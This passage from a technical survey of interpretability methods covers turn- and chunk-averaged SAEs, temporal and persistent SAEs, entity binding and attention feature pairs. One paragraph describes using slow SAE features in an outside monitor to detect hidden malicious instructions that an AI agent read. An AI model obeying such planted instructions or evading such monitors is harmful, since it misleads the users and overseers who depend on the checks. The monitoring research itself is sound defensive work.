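Their broader test used 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. They changed a source feature throughout its turn, measured the effect on the target feature, and compared that effect with the edge weight. Nearly all effects had the predicted sign. The correlation between predicted and measured sizes was substantial but fell as conversations got longer, and it was weakest for turn-averaged features. The edge weights are calculated on the assumption that effects add up in proportion to the size of the change, and the researchers think departures from this assumption accumulate over longer texts.

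By contrast, the completeness and replacement scores, which measure how much of a graph runs through features rather than error nodes, rose with conversation length for all three kinds of SAE. The nested SAE had the highest scores at every length. These increases are evidence against the expectation that dictionaries explain less as a text grows.

The researchers suggest that longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or that the raw input tokens may account for a smaller share of the influence, but they tested neither idea. The result is compatible with the earlier calculation, in which replacement fell as steps were added to a chain, because extra turns add starting points for paths without making the paths longer. These graphs have features at only four layers, so a path can pass through at most four features however long the conversation is.

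The scores are thus good evidence that length alone needn't make graphs less complete, at least up to six turns. They are weaker evidence that the graphs are correct. In longer conversations, error nodes accounted for less of the graph, but the edges predicted the effects of interventions less accurately.

### Averages of ordinary text

Chunk-level SAEs extend averaging to text that has no turns. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, cut documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on a middle-to-late layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Their Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs a chunk's own average, just as a turn-averaged SAE reconstructs a turn's. Their Cross-Chunk SAE encodes the average of one chunk and tries to predict the average of its neighbour. For neighbouring chunks $A$ and $B$, the main part of its loss is

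$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\Big(\lVert \bar{x}_B - \text{dec}(\text{enc}(\bar{x}_A))\rVert_2^2 + \lVert \bar{x}_A - \text{dec}(\text{enc}(\bar{x}_B))\rVert_2^2\Big)$$

Averaging still preserves a word that a chunk repeats often. When the SAE predicts the neighbouring chunk instead, encoding such a word helps less unless the word is likely to appear in both chunks. Encoding a subject the chunks share helps even if their vocabulary differs. A third version, Joint-Chunk, trains one dictionary on both tasks.

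Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary and showed a language model ten passages that strongly activated each one. A feature counted as high-level if a single concept fitted at least six of the passages and no simple rule about wording could explain them. In Mean-Chunk, which uses averaging, 34.8% of the features were high-level, compared with 17.2% in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

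Cross-Chunk did best at finding related passages. The task was to match one chunk to another from the same document, chosen from 749 candidates of equal length, when the two shared very few words. Cross-Chunk ranked the right chunk in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE. The task resembles Cross-Chunk's training, which also depends on what two chunks of a document have in common.

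The gap was most striking for passages in which someone abandons a plan and tries another. Language models wrote versions of these passages without tell-tale words such as "wait". A Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of them, while the best features of two token-level SAEs detected under 5%.

The test was unusually hard for the token-level SAEs because the rewrites removed the words that had activated their features. On the original passages, one of these SAEs had the highest detection rate, averaged over five kinds of reasoning. The test shows that averaged features can depend less on particular words, but it doesn't measure how often this matters in ordinary text.

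Chunk-level training has a more basic limitation for long prompts. Wang and colleagues ran the language model on each chunk separately, so no attention passed between chunks. This prevents the encoder from accessing the text it has to predict, but it also means the SAE never trains on activations that combine information from more than 512 tokens. The model produces such activations when it combines distant parts of a long prompt.

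### Features that change slowly

Other designs keep a separate code for each token but connect neighbouring codes. Temporal SAEs, from Bhalla and colleagues, assume that a passage's meaning changes slowly while its grammar changes from word to word. They set aside 20% of the features as "high-level" and train these to be similar on adjacent tokens. With $z_i$ for the high-level features of token $i$ in a training batch and $z_i'$ for those of the token just before it, the loss for that token is

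$$\mathcal{L}_i = \mathcal{L}_{\text{high}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{all}} - \log\frac{e^{\cos(z_i,\,z_i')}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(z_i,\,z_j')}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{high}}$ is the reconstruction error from high-level features alone, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}}$ is the error from all features. The sum in the last term, over pairs from different texts, prevents the SAE from making neighbours similar by using the same features everywhere. The full version adds a mirror image of the last term.

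For example, in a batch of two pairs, identical features on all tokens would give a last term of $-\log\tfrac12 \approx 0.69$. Features with a similarity of 0.9 to their own neighbour and 0.1 to the other text would give about 0.37, so the loss favours features that distinguish the two texts.

On Gemma 2 2B, the Temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance, the same as a nested SAE without the last term. Its high-level features changed more gradually. Their largest jump between tokens averaged 0.10, compared with 0.15 for the corresponding group in the nested SAE. Simple classifiers also predicted an exam question's subject better from the Temporal SAE's features, with little or no loss in identifying parts of speech.

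Bhalla and colleagues then joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopaedia article about *Animal Farm* and an algebra question into one text. The most active features mostly switched on and off at the boundaries between passages, so their activity gave a readable outline of the text. Some stayed active into the next, unrelated passage, which may mean the model still held information from the previous one.

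The choice of tokens to compare affects what the features represent. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier one, up to about 25 tokens back, a classifier using a small set of features scored 0.11 higher at identifying which question a token came from and 0.10 lower on grammar.

The division into high-level and low-level features doesn't always work as intended. On Pythia-160M, Bhalla and colleagues found jumps of 0.09 in the high-level group and 0.17 in the low-level group. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* repeats the comparison on the same model and finds the opposite pattern, with 0.18 in the high-level group and 0.11 in the low-level group. The two studies agree on Gemma.

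Persistent SAEs avoid a fixed division by learning how slowly each feature should fade. A feature's new activity $a_j(t)$ is sparse, as usual, but the decoder reconstructs the activation from a running state:

$$s_j(t) = \rho_j\, s_j(t-1) + (1-\rho_j)\, a_j(t), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_t \Big\lVert x_t - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_j s_j(t)\,d_j \Big\rVert_2^2$$

The persistence $\rho_j$ lies between 0 and 0.999, and training raises it if carrying feature $j$ forward improves later reconstructions. Without new activity, a feature with $\rho_j = 0.15$, close to the median, retains about 2% of its state after two tokens, while one with $\rho_j = 0.99$ retains 37% after 100 tokens.

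These SAEs explained 93% of the variance on Pythia-160M and 73% on Gemma 2 2B, about as much as ordinary SAEs. The slowest 1% of features contained much of the information about a passage's subject. In sequences made by joining exam questions from different fields, a classifier using features chosen for slowness tracked the current subject almost as well as one using features chosen with subject labels. Slow features tended to activate on punctuation and conjunctions, and fast ones on nouns.

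Slow features were harder to name. On Gemma, automatically written descriptions scored 0.79 for slow features and 0.89 for fast ones. The scoring used positions where a feature became newly active, and a comma halfway through a text about law reveals little about a feature that tracks the subject of law. Per-token naming may therefore be the wrong test for slow features, but a reader still needs names to use these features in an explanation.

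The researchers also tested how long a warning signal lasts. They used Gemma 2 2B as an outside monitor, running it on records of an AI agent that had read a hidden malicious instruction, for example in an email. A classifier trained at the end of the email or other untrusted text detected the instruction best from fast features or ordinary SAE features. Up to 350 tokens later, detection from those features had fallen towards chance, while slow features still gave a usable signal.

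A signal can last in the SAE after the model's own activations no longer contain the information, because a feature with the highest allowed persistence keeps 70% of its state over 350 tokens. The researchers acknowledge that a lasting signal can come from this carried state or from renewed activity in response to the model. They also found that adding the slow features' directions to Gemma's activations changed its answer about whether an attack had occurred. This shows that Gemma is sensitive to those directions, but not that it had kept the information by itself or that the original agent used it.

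### Predictable and novel parts

Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which divides each activation into what the preceding text predicts and what the current token adds. An attention module computes the predictable code $z_t^{\text{pred}}$ with the help of earlier activations, and an ordinary SAE codes the remainder as $z_t^{\text{new}}$. Both codes use the same directions, which are the columns of the matrix $D$:

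$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \Big( \lVert x_t - D(z_t^{\text{pred}} + z_t^{\text{new}})\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z_t^{\text{new}}) \Big)$$

The sparsity penalty applies only to the novel code. On web text, this method and a BatchTopK SAE both had a normalised error of 0.139. The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction by vector length.

The two codes carry different information. Lubana and colleagues separated the slow and fast changes in Gemma 2 2B's activations and measured how similar each was to the codes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictable code's similarity to the slow changes was 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for ordinary SAEs. In 50 synthetic stories with clearly marked events, the predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar if both tokens belonged to the same event. Ordinary SAE features mainly grouped tokens by word, putting every "and" together.

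The predictable code also did better on sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. Its pattern of similarities between words matched the correct reading, whereas the pattern from ordinary SAE features matched the misleading one. The meaning here depends on how familiar words combine, though only within a single short sentence.

The method can be difficult to train. In a layer about 80% of the way through a Llama model, the novel part took over most of the reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context that isn't needed to predict the next word, in which case ordinary SAEs may suit those layers better. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* puts the attention module at about a billion parameters, compared with one extra number per feature for a Persistent SAE. It also reports that Temporal Feature Analysis reconstructs less accurately at the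 same budget.

### Whether a summary shows how the parts were combined

A good summary of a passage can omit what an answer depends on. An average ignores order, so swapping the cities in the prompt about Alice and Bob leaves the average at the model's input unchanged. In later layers, attention may have added information about Bob to the activation for "London", so the averages can differ. But the difference may be small, and a turn-averaged SAE is unlikely to use one of its 128 active features to represent it.

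The choice of passage matters. If the tenants' meeting were a transcript and each passage were one speaker's turn, averaging would keep the speakers apart. A graph might then show that two turns by the same person influenced the answer, one offering to host and one giving an address. This wouldn't explain how the model matched the two turns, but it would narrow thousands of tokens to two short passages, which a researcher could then examine token by token. A nested SAE would allow both steps with the same dictionary.

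The turn-averaged study tested whether graphs can find the relevant passage. The researchers wrote a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) with twelve paragraphs on different topics. They asked eight questions, each calling for one paragraph, and measured that paragraph's share of the prompt's influence on the answer. In every case the share was higher than for a neutral question, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points with turn-averaged features. Per-token and nested features gave almost the same results.

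For a multiplication question, the mathematics paragraph's share of the influence rose from 6.2% to 7.0%, still below the 8.3% that each of the twelve paragraphs would have if influence were divided equally. The graphs reflect the relevant instruction, but someone who looked for the most influential paragraph would often pick the wrong one. Finding the right one required a comparison with a neutral question.

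An experiment by Lubana and colleagues comes closer to testing whether a model combines information across a prompt. They assigned everyday words such as "apple" and "car" to the nodes of a small graph and wrote out a 500-token random walk through it. The connections were arbitrary, so the model could learn which words were neighbours only by combining evidence from different parts of the walk. Gemma 2 2B did so, and its predictions came to follow the graph.

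When Lubana and colleagues plotted the predictable codes in two dimensions, the layout of the network was clearly visible, while codes from ordinary SAEs showed it only in part. Replacing the last token's predictable code with that of another word changed the model's predictions to fit the network for four of the nine words, and no other kind of code did this for any. However, the predictable code has no sparsity penalty, so many of its features can be active at once. The code that best captured how the prompt's parts fitted together therefore doesn't provide a short list of features that people can name.

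## Keeping track of which fact belongs to whom

To follow that walk, Gemma had to record arbitrary pairings between words. Researchers call this "binding" when the pairing joins an entity to one of its attributes. The prompt "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London. Where does Bob live?" is about the smallest example.

Swapping the two cities changes the right answer but not which names and places appear in the text. One can argue from this that a list of active features can't explain the answer, because if both texts activate the same concepts and the model gets both right, the list must be missing whatever determines the answer.

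The conclusion follows if both texts activate the same features, but they may not. For example, a feature could mean "belongs to the first person named", and it would then be active at the token "Paris" in only one of the texts. The argument therefore depends on how models store bindings.

### Ways to store a pairing

Simply adding up the vectors for Alice, Paris, Bob and London loses the pairing, just as averaging does. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe a remedy called additive matrix binding, which multiplies vectors by different matrices before adding them. With a matrix $A$ for one fact and $B$ for the other, the text about Alice and Bob becomes

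$$r = A(v_{\text{Alice}} + v_{\text{Paris}}) + B(v_{\text{Bob}} + v_{\text{London}})$$

Swapping the cities now changes $r$. If $A$ and $B$ are random rotations, $Av_{\text{Paris}}$ and $Bv_{\text{Paris}}$ are almost at right angles, so an SAE could learn them as separate features, "Paris in fact 1" and "Paris in fact 2". The lists for the two texts would then differ, but the dictionary would be larger, because the nine addresses in the tenants' minutes could require up to nine features for each city.

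Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence that real language models do something more economical. In their account, each group of an entity and its attribute has a binding ID $k$, and the model adds a vector for that ID to the vector for the content:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $e$ is an entity such as Alice and $a$ an attribute such as Paris. Suppose an SAE has learned features for the cities and for the ID vectors. Its lists for the two texts would be:

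| Text | At "Paris" | At "London" | Pooled over both tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice in Paris, Bob in London | Paris, group 1 | London, group 2 | Paris, London, group 1, group 2 |
| Alice in London, Bob in Paris | Paris, group 2 | London, group 1 | Paris, London, group 1, group 2 |

The argument applies to a pooled list, such as the features of a whole turn, but it may not apply to a separate list for each token. Even then, a "group 2" label on both Bob and the city doesn't explain how the model links them until someone shows that the model matches the two labels.

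A model could also store the pairing in how strongly its features are active. *Order by Scale*, a 2025 study of a small attention-only transformer, found that the model represented the order of two items by the relative sizes of their vectors in a weighted sum. A list of active features would distinguish the two orders only if it included their strengths. A follow-up, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition*, trained SAEs on this model. One feature's value correlated at 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first item than to the second. Scaling that feature made the model swap 49.8% of all its outputs, and 77.8% of those where the feature was active.

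Language models appear to mix several methods. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, separated three of them by moving an activation from one text to another. One of their texts has the pairs Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie and Tim–tea, followed by a question about Tim. Another has Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam and Tim–tea, followed by a question about Ann. The researchers took the activation at the end of the question about Ann and put it in the same place in the question about Tim. The model's new answer then depends on what that activation contains:

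- If it contains a position ("pair 2"), the model answers "jam".
- If it contains the name "Ann", the model answers "ale", which is Ann's drink in the text about Tim.
- If it contains a pointer to the answer itself, the model answers "pie".

With 20 groups in the text, position determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's behaviour, and many of the remaining answers came from groups near the right position. The models relied more on the other two methods for these middle groups. A simulation combining all three methods predicted the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement, and it also worked on much longer inputs with ordinary text between the groups.

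A feature for "belongs to the first person named" is therefore plausible, but the model itself may represent "belongs to the fifth of nine people" imprecisely. An explanation for the tenants' minutes would probably have to combine approximate positions with names. Two of the tenants are also moving, so the model has to update its record. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, traced such updates to a small group of attention heads in Gemma and Llama models.

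### A binding circuit in a two-layer model

A record of pairings is useful only if the model can look things up in it, and attention does the looking up. At each token, a head computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. The score between a later token $t$ and an earlier token $u$ is the dot product of $t$'s query and $u$'s key, up to a constant, and the scores determine the attention weights:

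$$s_{tu} = q_t \cdot k_u, \qquad \alpha_{tu} = \frac{e^{s_{tu}}}{\sum_{w \le t} e^{s_{tw}}}$$

The head then moves the values to token $t$ in proportion to the weights, so a key works like an address and a value like the contents stored there. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues split each head into a query-key (QK) circuit that determines where the head attends and an output-value (OV) circuit that determines what it moves.

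*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, a 2026 study, shows this arrangement in a model small enough to analyse completely. The model has two attention layers with two heads each, and no MLPs. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up by one of the researchers, reports that the team trained it on 16 million synthetic prompts. Each prompt contains five to eight facts, such as "Alice lives-in Paris", each made of an entity, a relation and a second entity, and followed by a comma. The query gives the relation before the entity ("lives-in Alice ?"), so the model can't succeed by continuing a sequence it has already seen. The model answered every test prompt correctly.

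The researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a variable from an activation, to find where the model stored each piece of a fact. At the comma, one first-layer head wrote the entity and the relation, which together form the address, and the other head wrote the answer, or payload. Probes recovered both with 100% accuracy. Before the first layer, a probe for the payload at the comma scored 1.13%, about what guessing among 100 possibilities would give.

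The address has a simple form. The researchers averaged the address vectors for each of the 1,000 pairs of entity and relation, and compared the averages with a sum:

$$\text{address}(E, R) \approx \mu + u_E + v_R$$

Here $\mu$ is a shared average, $u_E$ depends only on the entity and $v_R$ only on the relation. The sum explained 99.8% of the variance between pairs, so the model builds each address from two reusable parts instead of memorising 1,000 separate addresses.

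The second layer finds the matching fact by comparing queries with keys. In every test prompt, the query at the question mark scored highest with the key at the correct fact's comma, by a wide margin. When the researchers copied the right fact's address onto a wrong fact, the model favoured neither answer, which confirmed that it uses the addresses. When they also corrupted the original address, the model switched to the wrong fact's payload, and the logit difference went from 24.46 in favour of the right answer to 24.49 in favour of the wrong one.

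They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 1,024 features, eight of them active per token on average. The reconstructions explained more than 99% of the variance and preserved the model's perfect accuracy, but the features matched some of the circuit's variables better than others. The researchers scored the best feature for each value of a variable by F1, which is 1 for a perfect feature and combines precision (how often the value is present when the feature is active) with recall (how often the feature is active when the value is present).

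| Variable | Where the SAE was trained | Average F1 of the best features |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Output of the address head | 0.585 |
| Relation | Output of the address head | 0.778 |
| Payload | Residual stream after the first layer | 0.958 |
| Entity and relation together | Residual stream after the first layer | 0.195 |

In the residual stream, a linear probe identified full addresses with 100% accuracy, while the SAE's features scored only 0.195. The dictionary passes the sufficiency test here but does poorly on naming.

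The score of 0.195 is weaker evidence of failure than it seems. An address is a sum of two parts, so a good dictionary would describe it with an entity feature and a relation feature rather than a feature for each combination. If the 1,000 addresses come from 100 entities and 10 relations, a perfect "Alice" feature would be active for ten addresses. For any one of them, its precision would be 0.1 and its recall 1, which gives an F1 of about 0.18. The scores of 0.585 and 0.778 are better evidence of failure, because the SAE did not cleanly recover even the separate parts at the output of the head that writes them. *Investigating Relational Composition* also describes the SAE results as less clear than the rest.

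The toy model shows that a model can store a binding and use it even when an SAE describes it badly. It can't show how often this happens in language models, which have MLPs and many more layers, and whose prompts don't state facts in a fixed format ending in a comma. Some of the toy model's structure seems to carry over. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) studies hybrid language models, which combine ordinary attention with linear attention, a kind that needs less computation. One block of linear-attention layers re-encodes the identity of tokens, and another determines which entry a later attention layer retrieves. With one exception, removing or transplanting single linear-attention layers had little effect, so the computation is more spread out across layers than in the toy model.

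*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) also finds separate stages. Two separate groups of layers in the second half of the model copy an entity's name, but they succeed only if early layers have attended to the same position. The details vary between model families. Oh and Demberg found clear binding information in both queries and keys in Gemma models, but mainly in keys in Llama models.

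### What frozen attention leaves out

If bindings work by matching queries with keys, circuit tracing omits the most important step, because it holds attention patterns fixed. For "Where does Bob live?", the graph could contain a strong edge from "London" features to the answer "London". If the cities in the prompt were swapped, the edge would run from "Paris" features to the answer "Paris". Both graphs would be correct, but neither would explain how the model chose the city.

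Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". Models do this with induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Here, the head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. The attribution graph omits this reason and shows only direct edges from "Sally" features to the answer. Researchers had explained induction in small models years earlier, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could count as a step backwards.

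The other failure involves a multiple-choice question, "In what year did World War II end?", with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the model's answer, "B", to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", but it does not show how the model knew that 1945 was right. When the researchers investigated further, they found three "correct answer" features that are active on the right option and strongly affect the answer. They could only guess how these features directed attention. One alternative they mention is a binding ID that groups "B" with "1945".

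Both prompts are short and contain ordinary text, so neither length nor distribution shift explains these failures. But frozen attention should matter more when a prompt contains more facts that could answer the question, because choosing among them becomes a larger part of the model's computation.

### Pairs of query and key features

Four months later, Anthropic's researchers published a way to explain attention scores. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, train SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. A score is the product of two activations and a matrix $W_{QK}$, so replacing each activation with its features splits the score into a sum over pairs:

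$$s_{tu} = \sum_i \sum_j f_i(x_t)\, f_j(x_u)\; d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j \;+\; \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

Feature $i$ is active at the token that attends and feature $j$ at the token that receives attention. For the question about Bob, suppose a "Bob" feature has strength 2 at the attending token, a "belongs to Bob" feature has strength 3 at "London", and the weight for this pair is 0.5. The pair then adds $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$ to the score for "London". At "Paris", the "Bob" feature pairs with a "belongs to Alice" feature of strength 3, and a weight of −0.1 subtracts 0.6 from the score. If everything else is equal, "London" gets $e^{3.6} \approx 37$ times as much attention as "Paris". These features are hypothetical, but a real pair of this kind would show why the token attends to "London", which the frozen graph does not.

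Only differences between scores matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the attention weights unchanged. So explaining why a head attended to "London" also requires explaining why it didn't attend to "Paris". Kamath and colleagues can calculate the pairs for every token but have no automatic way to pick out the important negative ones.

Ameisen and colleagues had warned that the number of feature pairs grows quadratically. With 100 active features at each token, one attention score has 10,000 pairs. The number of scores also grows quadratically with prompt length, so each head has about 3.6 million scores for the tenants' minutes, which are 2,700 tokens long. Kamath and colleagues therefore sort the feature pairs by size and examine only the heads that contribute most to a chosen edge of the attribution graph.

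Those contributions are hard to work out when the two features are many layers apart. With ten heads in each layer, information passing through one head in each of five layers can take 100,000 routes. Using SAEs at every layer avoids this problem because each edge then crosses only one layer. But this approach loses the linear edges that transcoders provide through MLPs, so an edge may hold only for the prompt being studied.

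On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method recovers most of the missing explanation. Some heads carry information from "Aunt" to "Sally", where a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle becomes active. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys of the most important heads (roughly 3–10% of all heads) and left the rest of the model's computation alone. The model stopped answering "Sally" and instead produced generic names for aunts.

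For the multiple-choice question, the important heads attend to "correct answer" features, especially when the context calls for a choice between options. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to A or C changed the answer to that option. This explains how the model selects an option it has marked as correct, but how it marks the option is only partly understood. The model seems to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of World War II, but error nodes hide the connections between tokens, so the researchers couldn't trace the process further.

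Another of their cases is close to a real example of the list-of-features argument. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both times, features on "banana" feed the features that judge the statement, and the differences between the two sets of "banana" features don't explain the different answers. The answer depends on which heads carry the information. Some heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and others when it doesn't. Changing the colour features in these heads' queries flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". A plain list of features would differ between the two prompts, since one contains "red", but it wouldn't show that the model uses attention to compare the colour with the fruit.

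These cases were selected, as the earlier attribution graphs were. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, applied the method to 129 two-option questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When the researchers put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%. "Refusal" features in the queries interacted with "harm detection" features in the keys, which lowered attention to the right option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. This is one of the better tests of the method on composition because the answer depends on combining two parts of the prompt, though the prompts are still short.

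Feature pairs from a few prompts may not describe a head's general behaviour. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied a head that joins the two tokens of a year, so that in "1776" it attends from "776" to "1". Judging by the feature pairs, the head appeared to do this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested each year, strong attention stopped after 1986. They also re-examined the head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, it attends more generally to content the model has marked as relevant, including when the model classifies sentiment or continues a dialogue. The features involved differ between tasks, and the researchers still have no description of this broader behaviour precise enough to test.

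The visible words can also be misleading, because a word may hold information copied from elsewhere in the text. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head copied Zambian features from the name of a Zambian charity to the unrelated word "a". A later head, which tends to connect a place with something that doesn't belong with it, then attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A long prompt gives a model many opportunities to store information in such unlikely places, and Luger and colleagues note that researchers have studied heads that often attend over long distances less than other heads. Kamath and colleagues list entity binding among the subjects they still want to study, so nobody has yet used their method to explain the prompt about Alice and Bob in a large model.

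### Dictionaries trained on attention

One way to reduce the number of pairs is to train dictionaries on attention itself. The easiest approach is to train an SAE on the output of an attention layer, but its features describe what arrived at a token and can't explain why the layer's heads attended where they did. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues added such features to attribution graphs and found them only moderately useful, because they were often easy to guess from the existing graph.

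Jermyn and colleagues preferred multi-token transcoders, in which each feature moves from one token to another using its own mixture of the model's attention patterns. In an 18-layer model, many of the 100,000 features had readable patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a list of 1s. When the researchers restricted each feature to a single head, they needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. They take this as moderate evidence that models spread some attention behaviours over several heads, which would make an explanation based on single heads incomplete. Multi-token transcoders take the attention patterns from the original model, so they don't explain how those patterns arise.

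Jermyn and colleagues tried to explain the model's attention patterns with a dictionary of matched query and key features. Each query feature interacts only with its matching key feature, so the number of interactions grows in proportion to the number of features. The simplest version didn't reproduce the patterns accurately with a reasonable number of active features. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of what the dictionary captured, however large it was. Some of these were quite specific, such as one for surnames, but the researchers came to suspect that simple pairs of directions can't capture attention well.

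*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which replaces an attention layer with many small heads, only some of which are active at each token. Each head writes in a single direction, like an SAE feature. Lorsa learns its own query-key circuits, which groups of heads share. These circuits are as large as the original model's because performance dropped when the researchers made them smaller. A head's output is therefore easy to name, but the reason it attends to a particular token can still be complicated. Luger and colleagues add that Lorsa splits behaviours such as copying, which can move many kinds of information, across many heads.

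Neuronpedia now offers graphs for the small model Qwen3-1.7B that combine transcoder features with Lorsa heads. For each Lorsa head, the site lists the query and key features that contribute most to its attention, so a reader can follow a path through attention and check why it exists. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides a head's query-key space directly into a few interpretable parts. Some of these parts represent binding, which suggests that looking for bindings in the query-key space may work better than looking among residual stream features.

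*Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, November 2026) is a small example that combines several of these ideas. It replaces the parts of GPT-2 with three kinds of transcoder: one for queries and keys, one for values and one for MLPs. The query and key transcoders are trained to reproduce the attention pattern of every head in a layer, using about 10 to 20 active features per token for queries and the same for keys. Each attention score then has 100 to 400 feature pairs, compared with 10,000 when each token has 100 active features. The number of token pairs stays the same, at about 500,000 per head for a 1,000-token prompt.

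## New combinations of familiar concepts

Explaining attention through pairs of features helps only if the features represent things that recur across prompts. The minutes of the tenants' meeting contain ordinary concepts (names, cities, moving house, offering to host) in a combination that probably no training text contained. A dictionary with a feature for each concept could describe the minutes well, but one with features for common combinations might have none that fit.

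### Red circles and blue squares

Suppose a model has four concepts, red, blue, circle and square. Their directions $r$, $b$, $c$ and $s$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Every input shows one colour and one shape, each with strength 1, so a red circle produces the activation $r + c$. A dictionary can describe it as two parts or as one pair:

$$r + c \;=\; 1\cdot r + 1\cdot c \;=\; \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{r+c}{\sqrt{2}}$$

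Both dictionaries need four features, and both reconstruct all four kinds of input perfectly. Representing two concepts with separate features takes two active features and gives an L1 penalty of 2, while a single feature for the pair gives a penalty of 1.41. Sparsity therefore favours pair features. *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* makes this argument about L1 penalties in general. The incentive grows with the number of concepts. For $n$ concepts of equal strength, the penalty is $n$ with separate features and $\sqrt{n}$ with a single combined feature.

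Now remove red circles from the training data. The dictionary of pairs has only "red square", "blue circle" and "blue square" left. If it meets a red circle and uses these three pairs in the amounts $p$, $q$ and $g$, none of them negative, the squared error is

$$(1-p)^2 + (1-q)^2 + (p+g)^2 + (q+g)^2$$

The smallest possible squared error is 1, at $p = q = \tfrac12$ and $g = 0$. Since the squared length of $r + c$ is 2, half of it remains unexplained. The active features are "red square" and "blue circle", so a reader would conclude that the input shows two objects, neither of which is there. Negative strengths would solve the problem, because $(r+s) + (b+c) - (b+s) = r + c$, but an SAE doesn't allow them. The dictionary of parts reconstructs the red circle exactly.

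Training on real text also favours features for individual concepts over features for their combinations. With 20 colours and 50 shapes, a dictionary needs 70 features to represent each colour and shape separately, but 1,000 to represent every pair. Concepts also vary in strength. If red has strength 0.2 and circle 0.9, a single "red circle" feature leaves 29% of the squared length unexplained, while separate features for red and circle explain all of it.

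In 2024, researchers tested the argument on a toy network that compressed four such concepts into two dimensions. Most of their SAEs learned pairs of concepts, even when the strengths of the two concepts varied independently. Including inputs with only one concept helped, but not reliably, even when they made up three quarters of the total. Penalizing similar directions didn't help.

Readers objected that the test was unfair. The toy network had stored the two colours as opposite directions and had done the same with the two shapes, so when the strengths varied, the activations filled a flat square. The square's diagonals describe it as well as its sides do, and nothing in the activations indicated which description the experimenters intended. One of the experimenters agreed that the pairs were the data's real features in the version where both strengths were always equal. An SAE can be wrong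 to learn "red circle" only if its training data contained evidence that red and circle are separate.

### When a specific feature replaces a general one

Absorption is a merger of this kind between a specific concept and a general one that always accompanies it, as "dog" accompanies "labrador". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) first produced it with four made-up concepts in a space of 50 dimensions. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made concept 1 occur only with concept 0. The SAE's feature for concept 1 now pointed towards the sum of the two, and its feature for concept 0 switched off whenever concept 1 was present. The SAE can still reconstruct its input perfectly when this happens, so measuring reconstruction error won't reveal the problem.

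Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models by testing for a word's first letter, since the right answer is known for every word. Gemma-2-2B can name the first letter after a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T". For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations and compared it with the SAE feature closest to it in direction. No SAE did as well as the probes. In SAEs with a low L0, the features were usually right when active but missed many words. With a high L0, they caught more words but were also active on many wrong ones.

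In one SAE, feature 6510 looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not activate on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to forms of the word "short", activates instead. It points only about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction but activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that concept. Switching it off affected the model's choice of letter far more than switching off any other feature. Once the "starts with S" component was removed from its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

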